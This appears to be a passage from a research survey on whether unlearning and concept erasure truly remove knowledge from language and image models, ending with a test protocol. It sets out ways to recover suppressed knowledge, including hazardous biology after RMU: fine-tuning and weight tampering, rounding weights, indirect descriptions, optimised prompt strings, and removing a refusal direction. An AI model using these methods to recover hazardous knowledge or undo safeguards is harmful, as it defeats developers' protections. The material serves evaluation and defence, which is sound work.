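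The experiment with invented people is good evidence that how a model stores a fact depends on the direction in which it learned it. If GPT-3 had stored a single, symmetrical link between Daphne Barrington and her film, learning the link in one direction should have helped at least a little in the other. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" changes the model's representation of A to include information about B, because this helps to predict B. That training step does not reward changing the representation of B to include information about A. They also cite Meng and colleagues, whose edits change a fact in only one direction, and Geva and colleagues, who describe stored facts as pairs that lead from a key to a value.

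Unlearning may be one-sided in the same way. Training against prompts that start from a name should mainly damage recall that starts from the name. The model might then be unable to say what Daphne Barrington directed but still name her when asked who directed the film, provided it had learned the fact in that order too. This would fit the test of ERUF on musicians, whose names survived unlearning much better when the prompt only described them.

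Some indirect prompts should also fail for reasons unrelated to suppression. If every training sentence about a person begins with their name, the model may never have learned to produce the name from a description. This could partly explain why Llama 3.1 seldom identified those musicians from plain descriptions even before unlearning.

Berglund and colleagues didn't test unlearning. If a fact often appears in the training data in both orders ("A is B" and "B is A"), a model might form one shared representation of it. A researcher could test this by teaching a model invented facts in both orders, unlearning them in one order and testing recall in the other. If recall fell as much in the second order as in the first, the model probably wouldn't be storing the two orders separately.

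The reversal curse also depends on how developers train a model. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learns to fill gaps in a text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. A new fine-tuning method then raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversal tasks. Berglund and colleagues' models date from 2023 or earlier, so current ones may be less prone to the reversal curse.

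### How the training text affects later removal

How the training data words a fact may affect how hard it is to unlearn. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) tested this in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, using invented people so that they controlled every sentence the models saw about those people. They fine-tuned three small models on the facts, giving some facts one sentence and others three paraphrases. They then unlearned some of the facts with gradient ascent or Task Vector.

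The result was scored by making the unlearning gradually stronger and plotting how much of the other knowledge remained against how much of the target knowledge remained. The area under this curve is 1 if only the target knowledge disappears, and 0.5 if both kinds disappear at the same rate.

Unlearning was harder when the target facts had three paraphrases, and easier when the facts to be kept had them. When every fact had three, unlearning still worked modestly better overall than when every fact had one. In an earlier version of the paper (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025), which used a slightly different set of models, paraphrasing every fact improved the score in 18 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in five, and the average score rose by about 0.03.

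If a model stores each wording of a fact separately, that could explain why paraphrased targets are harder to unlearn, since the method has to suppress every wording. But a model trained on three versions of a fact probably also remembers it more strongly. Training on three copies of one sentence would have helped to separate these explanations. The benefit of paraphrasing everything suggests instead that the wordings share a representation. Wu and colleagues suggest that varied wording leads a model to organise its knowledge better, so that unlearning can target it more precisely. In the earlier version, three paraphrases also raised the probability Llama 2 gave to the correct completion from 0.47 to 0.68 for a wording it hadn't seen.

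The clearest result is that unlearning a single fact was almost completely ineffective (scores near 0.5) when the training data combined someone's birthplace, job and relatives in one short biography. Removing everything about a person worked better. So did writing the biography with one fact per sentence, which raised the scores by 0.09 to 0.14 in the earlier version.

This fits the idea that a model gathers information about a subject before it extracts one attribute. Wu and colleagues cite work by Allen-Zhu and Li in which a person's name comes to encode all the facts in their biography. If unlearning a person's birthplace damages that encoding, it will also damage the model's knowledge of their job. A method that carefully protects knowledge of the job may therefore leave much of the knowledge of the birthplace intact.

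The sample test sentences from the family data still name the people involved, so these results concern rewording more than indirect prompts. They may also not carry over to facts from a model's original training. *Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) used 28,600 facts from Wikidata to compare unlearning such facts directly with unlearning them after first fine-tuning the model on them. Unlearning went more smoothly after fine-tuning. Direct unlearning was unstable, and the model was prone to relearning the facts or losing much else.

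### Working out a fact that no training text states

Reconstruction is possible only if a model can combine evidence that it met separately. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between a city identified only by a codename, such as "City 50337", and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. They added random errors to the distances so that the model couldn't match them with memorised figures. The hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with about 5,000 examples for each, and no example revealed which city a codename stood for.

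When the researchers asked for a city's real name, the fine-tuned models gave the right one 56% of the time on average, compared with 20% for picking at random from the five. The models could also use what they had inferred, giving the correct local food an average probability of 57% when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

The inference probably took place during training. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt and didn't let GPT-3.5 reason in writing, it essentially failed.

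A model could therefore infer a dangerous fact even after a developer removes every statement of it from the training data. However, Treutlein and colleagues called this ability unreliable and thought 2024 models were unlikely to show it in situations that matter for safety. Their data was also much more favourable to such inference than ordinary text, because it contained thousands of examples about one narrow question. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both, so the ability may grow as models improve.

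The models had already learned about Paris. They then learned that an unfamiliar name referred to it, which isn't quite the same as rebuilding a lost concept. Learning such a link is almost the opposite of removing one, and it suggests how a removed link could return. If later training data contains enough indirect facts about a name, the model might connect the name with the concept again, even if no text states the connection. This is another reason for relearning tests to hold out facts that the retraining data doesn't imply.

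Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) later reproduced part of the result in an open model, Gemma 3, in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They left the model's 12 billion weights unchanged and trained small add-ons. The model could hardly identify the hidden cities or arithmetic functions with add-ons at every layer, but with an add-on at just one well-chosen layer, it did well on an arithmetic function and had some success with cities. Wang and colleagues think the smaller add-on probably helped by keeping the model from fitting its training examples too closely.

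Wang and colleagues then found that, whatever the text, the single add-on came close to adding the same list of numbers, scaled up or down, to the model's activity. Training such a list directly, and adding it only at the codename's tokens, also worked. They therefore suggest that the model already has a general representation of the concept, which many of its abilities use, and that training moves the codename towards it.

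If Wang and colleagues are right, this supports the shared representation that the cut-route account assumes. Repeated training runs for the same function produced quite different lists of numbers, which also differed from the list that would turn the codename's activity into the real concept's. Several routes may therefore lead to one concept, and an edit that blocks one could leave others open. But they present this as a loose hypothesis and didn't test it on a model that had unlearned anything.

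In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that the same mechanism produces both correct and false inferences in five models, because the models associate things whether or not one implies the other. Reconstructed answers should therefore include some plausible mistakes. The Harry Potter model could have been relying on such associations when it placed one of the makers of the Marauder's Map at the wrong school, though a damaged memory could produce the same error.

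### How a description gets past an edited name in an image model

In an image model, each word in a prompt makes its own contribution to the picture. For one patch of an unfinished picture, a cross-attention layer calculates

Σ a_i V d_i

where d_i is the vector for word i, V is the matrix that determines what the word adds, and a_i is the share of the patch's attention that the word receives. An edit such as UCE's changes V mainly for the name and for words with similar vectors.

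Suppose V d_i is a single number for how much a word makes the patch look like a dog, with invented values of 10 for "dog", 6 for "wagging", 5 for "tail" and 1 for "loyal". The developer's edit lowers the value for "dog" to 0. If a prompt gives "dog" 90% of the attention and the other words add nothing, the total falls from 9 to 0. A description that gives "wagging" and "tail" 40% each and "loyal" 20% totals 4.6 before and after the edit, because it doesn't contain the word "dog".

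In real models, however, the text encoder mixes information between words before they reach these layers. After "a loyal companion with a wagging", the vector for "tail" may already resemble the one for "dog", and the edit would then affect it too. This could explain why, in Wei and colleagues' tests, long descriptions of erased objects kept only 34% to 50% of their original success after ESD, UCE and MACE. If the edits had only cut the link between the name and the concept, the descriptions would have worked almost as well as before.

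The layers that draw details such as fur and a muzzle lie outside cross-attention, and neither UCE nor the ESD-x version of ESD changes them. Lu and colleagues could therefore often get these models to complete a partial picture of something they would rarely draw when given its name. This result fits avoidance of the concept better than its removal.

### Which account fits which case

Refusal is the clearest example of steering, since removing one direction from a model's activity can largely switch refusal off. The Taboo models learned their secret word from hints alone, much as GPT-3.5 inferred Paris from distances. They also look like a case of steering when they give hints, because the logit lens can find the word at a middle layer while the model writes something else. When someone asks for the word directly, the lens rarely finds it, which is closer to what we would expect from a cut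 route.

RMU is harder to classify. It disturbs the model's activity in early layers, which could stop later layers from retrieving anything about a subject. That would cut the route for a whole field rather than for one name. Separate stores are an unlikely explanation, because in Dang and colleagues' test of a method closely related to RMU, texts about computer security also restored knowledge of biology.

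Qian and colleagues rounded the weights of models that had undergone gradient ascent and NPO, and suppressed answers returned. Reconstruction can't explain most of those answers, because rounding supplies no facts. But the test doesn't distinguish a cut route from steering, since small changes to the weights could produce either.

| Case | Account that fits best | What the evidence can't separate |
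|---|---|---|
| Erased objects described to Stable Diffusion | Cut route | Separate stores, or some reconstruction from the description |
| Erased concepts completed from part of a picture | Cut route for UCE and ESD | Recall from reconstruction based on the partial picture; for gradient ascent, removal from general damage |
| Copyrighted characters | None needed for DALL·E 3's name filter, which left the model unchanged | Recall from reconstruction when a prompt describes the costume in detail |
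| Llama 2 and Harry Potter | Cut route or separate stores, since some words survive without their source | These two from each other, or either from mistakes that the original model also makes |
| Multi-step questions | Cut route or steering after gradient ascent and NPO; reconstruction for family facts that follow from others | Cut route from steering; a remembered fact from a lucky guess |
| Hazardous knowledge after RMU | Cut route or steering that affects a whole subject | These two from each other |
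| Refusals and censored answers | Steering for refusals | For censored answers, steering from separate stores of the official and the accurate account |
| Secret words | Steering when the model gives hints | Steering from a cut route when someone asks for the word directly |

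## What indirect prompts, retraining and probes each prove

Indirect prompts, retraining and probes can each appear to find a concept that suppression removed, or miss one that it left in place. They fail for different reasons because each needs a different kind of access and changes something different.

| | Indirect prompts | Retraining | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Ability to send prompts | The weights, or a fine-tuning service | The model's internal activity |
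| What the tester changes | The prompt | The weights | Nothing in the model |
| What counts as success | The concept appears in the output | Facts left out of the retraining return | A classifier reads the concept from the activity |
| False positive | The prompt supplies the concept, as a full description of Mario's costume can | The retraining teaches the concept, as a few photographs can with DreamBooth | The probe learns something else, such as a quirk of each Taboo model |
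| False negative | The wording is too weak, as with EMMA's descriptions of celebrities | The model is too damaged to recover, as after strong gradient ascent | The probe is too simple, as with RMU models that still gave way to jailbreaks |

Deeb and Roger match the tests to different threats. Direct prompts measure how often a model reveals something by accident, and a set of jailbreaks shows whether those jailbreaks work. Only retraining the model on some facts and testing it on others addresses whether the information is still in the weights. The retraining test matters most for open models, because outsiders can retrain them but can usually only send prompts to a commercial service.

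### Why a failed attempt proves little

A tester who can't recover a concept has learned only that those attempts didn't work. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that simple changes to the prompt raised accuracy on unlearning benchmarks by up to 1,750%. That is a relative figure, so it could mean a rise from 2% to 37%. In that case, a developer who stopped testing at 2% would have badly underestimated how much the model could still recall.

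Che, Casper and colleagues compared prompts with changes to the model itself in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They tested 65 versions of Llama 3 that had unlearned hazardous biology. The original model scored 70% on WMDP's biology questions. The best RMU version scored 26%, which rose to 34% with the most effective prompt and 57% after the most effective change to its weights or activations. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt. The same was true of 60 models when the prompts came from a method that the UK AI Security Institute had kept from most of the team.

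Che and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a model to estimate cautiously what an undiscovered prompt might achieve. Their fine-tuning used biology papers, so it may have taught the models some answers, though it lasted at most 16 steps.

Retraining can also fail to recover knowledge because the tester tries too few training settings. Deeb and Roger tested a model protected by RepNoise, a method designed to make fine-tuning harder. They searched a wider range of learning rates and training lengths than they had for other methods, and brought the model's accuracy up to that of the original after fine-tuning. With a narrower search, they might have concluded that RepNoise had removed the knowledge.

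Probes have their own blind spots. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, show mathematically how a model can hold an answer that has no effect on its output. Suppose one direction in R, the activity at the last layer, carries the answer, but moving along it raises every token's score by the same amount. Scores of 4 and 2 might become 7 and 5, which leaves the probabilities at 88% and 12%. If S is the sensitive answer, C is the text so far and Z is the next token, then under some assumptions about noise

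I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

Each I is the information that one quantity gives about another. μ_S is how far the answer moves the activity along the direction, N measures how much μ_S varies, and τ² is the variance of the noise. ε is how unevenly a move along the direction changes the scores. When ε is zero, the output reveals nothing about the answer, but the activity can still reveal a great deal because the second line doesn't contain ε.

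The proof shows only that this can happen. To find out whether it does, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output layer for each layer of several unlearned models, using some of the unlearned questions and answers for training and others for testing. In one example from a set of news articles, models unlearned with three different methods gave the wrong year for a party (2004, 2001 and 2000), but the new output layer at layer 28 gave the right year, 2005, for all three.

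These decoders also recovered information from RMU models that linear probes had missed. But a decoder trained on answers from the same collection of news could learn which years are likely. Running it on a model that never saw the articles would show how much of its success came from these learned patterns.

### Why a successful attempt needs two comparisons

Running a test on the base model shows how much the test itself raises scores. In Che and colleagues' experiments, the best prompt raised the original Llama 3 from 70% to 75%, although there was no suppression to undo. A gain of a few points in an unlearned model could therefore come from the prompt itself, not from undoing suppression.

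Testing a model that never learned the concept shows how much the test itself teaches or gives away. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried this with Phi-1.5, which was released before the TOFU questions about fictional authors existed. They fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions based on TOFU, then tested it on others. Its score on the held-out questions rose significantly, although it couldn't have known anything about the fictional authors beforehand. A tester might mistake the same rise in an unlearned model for recovered knowledge. Deeb and Roger's invented birth years gave much less away, so the choice of facts makes a large difference.

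Even a prompt can carry more information than it appears to. Feng and colleagues consider an optimised string of 100 tokens that raised an unlearned model's score on WMDP biology to nearly 55%. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the string can hold 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits. They estimate that encoding the correct answers would take about 1,430 bits (1,300 questions × 2 bits × 0.55).

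This shows that the string could have held the answers, but not that it did. The search had used fewer than ten questions, so it had no obvious source for the other answers. Feng and colleagues also trained a small Llama model until it had memorised the test, then used seven questions to optimise a string on that model. The string raised the score of the original Llama, which had not been trained on the test, from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that optimised prompts can inject knowledge. The string may instead have helped the model use what it already knew, or clues in the answer options. On any of these explanations, the gain did not come from reversing suppression.

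Scores also depend on the answer format. With an optimised string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when it had to pick a letter and 26.3% when it had to write the answer. Much of the higher score could come from the string making the model favour long options, which *Deep Ignorance* found to be right unusually often. Lynch and colleagues found that format also mattered for the Harry Potter model, which did badly at continuing stories but well on trivia.

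Feng and colleagues recommend adding a stricter test, the adversarial compression ratio. It divides the length of a passage by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. If the shortest prompt for a 40-token passage is eight tokens, the ratio is 5. The prompt is too short to spell out the passage, so the model must have supplied most of it, although a very predictable passage would need less memorisation. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which this ratio didn't change for Harry Potter material after Eldan and Russinovich's unlearning. A low ratio would not have been evidence that the knowledge was removed, since a model can know a fact without having memorised any particular text.

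Probes need similar comparisons, as well as control tasks with random labels. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) also fits its probes to an untrained model's activity, to the prompt's words alone and to random numbers. If a probe does as well with the words alone, its success is not evidence of what the model has learned.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) prevents a probe from learning the deleted material. It fits the probe to artificial-grammar sequences that follow only the retained rules, then tests it on sequences that use a deleted rule. A high score is therefore good evidence that the model still represents the deleted rule, but a low score could mean that the model now represents it in a different way.

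### Whether a suppressed model should match a retrained one

Perfect tests still wouldn't settle whether suppression had worked, because researchers disagree about its goal. The older view is that the suppressed model should be indistinguishable from a retrained one. Training involves chance, so the formal version compares probabilities. For every set T of possible models,

P(unlearned model is in T) ≤ e^ε P(retrained model is in T) + δ

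and the same must hold with the two models swapped. Small values of ε and δ mean a close match. Suppose 1% of retrained models would reveal someone's address. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.01, an unlearned model has at most a 2.1% chance of being one that reveals it. The developer doesn't have to list every possible harm in advance, because the limit applies to any behaviour.

Bogen and colleagues object that removing data doesn't control outputs. A model trained without a phone number may still produce it, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like. The retrained model also depends on what the developer decides to leave out. A developer who wants to remove Spider-Man could delete only the copyrighted pictures, or also delete photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, and each choice gives a different retrained model to match. Conversely, a filter that hides an output doesn't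 satisfy a law that requires deletion of the data. Bogen and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge each method against a specific legal or policy aim, and they suspect that the people involved often care most about outputs.

Retraining is also expensive. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls it infeasible for modern language models and notes that tests rely on substitutes. Invented facts allow a less expensive comparison, but they can be easier to unlearn than facts from a model's original training.

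Alkhatib and colleagues want to abandon the retrained model as the standard, partly because two models can have nearly the same weights and behave very differently. When they flipped the signs of some first-layer weights in five image classifiers, the weights changed by less than 2% overall, but accuracy fell by 12 to 82 percentage points. This is a good objection to measuring success by the distance between weights. It doesn't apply to the formal definition above, because T can be the set of all models that behave in a certain way.

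They also argue that a company can forge a training record that appears to show it never used someone's data. The possibility of forgery makes such a record unreliable as proof, but the company may still have unlearned the data properly.

Their third argument, that a retrained model can itself produce what the developer wanted to remove, is stronger. One example is SpongeBob, though photographs of SpongeBob toys may explain it. Another comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Retraining without some of the pictures cut accuracy on them from 84% to 33%. But when the model could give a set of likely labels, built to include the right one about 95% of the time, the set included it almost as often as before. This would be weaker evidence if the sets had also grown, since a longer list is more likely to include the right label.

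### Limits on what the model produces

Alkhatib and colleagues would replace the retrained model with two limits on outputs. A grader gives each output a score, and a = 1 if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Otherwise a = 0. An unlearning method meets the standard if

P_r(a = 1) ≥ 1 − α

P_f(a = 0) ≥ β

P_r is the probability for prompts about material the model should keep, and P_f is the probability for prompts about material it should forget. If the grader checks whether answers are correct, α is 5%, and β is 98%, the model must correctly answer at least 95% of questions about the retained material and no more than 2% of questions about the forgotten material. The definition does not involve a retrained model.

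The rate of correct answers in a sample must be below the limit to establish that the true rate is within it. With 1,000 randomly chosen questions about the forgotten material, a tester could have 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2% only if the model answered at most 12 correctly. Twenty correct answers would match the limit but leave a large chance that the true rate is higher.

The definition is flawed when the concern is harm rather than knowledge. Both conditions use the same grader, and higher scores are meant to be better. If the grader measured harmlessness, the second condition would require at least 98% of answers about the forgotten subject to be harmful. A developer would need a separate grader for each condition.

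A more serious objection is that the limits hold only if the test prompts resemble the prompts that users send. Users may send a larger share of indirect prompts than the test includes. In the test on musicians, models unlearned with ERUF produced the musician's name for 1.4% of requests by name and 9.7% of plain descriptions. If 5% of the test prompts are descriptions and the rest are requests by name, the overall rate is 1.8%, which is within the 2% limit. If half of users' prompts are descriptions, the rate for the same model is over 5%.

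Alkhatib and colleagues accept this limitation and point to statistical methods that adjust for such shifts. Those methods generally require some information about how the new prompts differ from the old ones, which a developer can't supply for a kind of description they haven't thought of.

Data-protection law raises another objection, because it covers the use of data as well as outputs. If a company trained on someone's records without consent, promising that the model will rarely repeat them doesn't resolve that person's complaint. Alkhatib and colleagues reply that unlearning has purposes beyond the law, and that separate research should stop people from reconstructing training data from the weights. Preventing reconstruction would protect the data, but the company would still have used it without consent.

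The law doesn't always require removal, however. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain results in the EU versions of its search engine, but not necessarily to delete the underlying information. They note that lawyers still disagree about how the right to erasure applies to trained models.

### Knowledge that the user puts back

Shumailov and colleagues used the tiger example to argue that even perfect removal can't replace filters, because a user can put the concept back by explaining it in the prompt. Given the right context c, the unlearned model M̂ can respond to a request x much as the original model M would, so that M̂(c, x) ≈ M(x).

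The argument applies only to controlling content, and Shumailov and colleagues explicitly exclude unlearning for privacy. Removal still makes misuse harder for people who don't know enough to write the context themselves. Filters can also fail, because a user can split a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless. Shumailov and colleagues add that a malicious user can learn from a refusal which information is valuable.

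These positions conflict less once a developer says what suppression is for. Ataee and Triantafillou adopt a distinction between "untraining", which removes the influence of particular data, and unlearning, which removes a broader concept or ability. They put TOFU closer to untraining and WMDP in unlearning. A retrained model is the natural standard for untraining. But if the aim is to keep a dangerous ability from users, matching a retrained model doesn't help if that model also has the ability.

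### A test protocol

The following order starts with the tests that add the least information to the model.

1. State whether the goal is to remove the influence of certain data, to remove knowledge of a concept or to limit outputs. Decide in advance what would count as failure.

2. Choose the comparison models: the base model and one that never learned the concept. If retraining is too expensive, use invented facts, or a model released before the facts existed. Run every test below on all three models with the same settings.

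3. Write prompts in separate groups, such as names, aliases, plain descriptions and related contexts. Have people check that each description identifies the target, and note what it gives away. Set aside prompts that don't work on the base model, since they can't show whether suppression worked.

4. Ask each question several times and in more than one format. For each group and format, use the formula from the TOFU comparison to calculate how much of the base model's advantage over the model that never learned the concept remains. If those two models score about the same, the test can't measure what survived.

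5. With access to the weights, lower their precision and repeat the prompts, since rounding supplies no facts. For an image model, also give all three models the same half-finished pictures to complete.

6. Fit probes to other facts and test them on the suppressed ones. Repeat this with an untrained model, with the words of the prompt alone and with random labels.

7. Run a relearning test with separate facts for retraining and testing, as Deeb and Roger did, and try several learning rates and training lengths. This step comes late because it changes the model, so run it on a copy.

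8. Test the complete product with its filters on, including prompts that explain the missing concept. Set a limit for each group of prompts separately, so that a large number of easy direct prompts can't hide failures on descriptions. Repeat the test when users find new ways to ask.

9. Conclude that knowledge survived if the suppressed model clearly outperforms the one that never learned the concept in steps 4 to 7. If it doesn't, report which attempts failed and how much effort went into them, without claiming that the concept is gone. Step 8 measures what users can obtain, so a good result there can justify releasing a product even when the model still holds the knowledge, provided the weights stay private.
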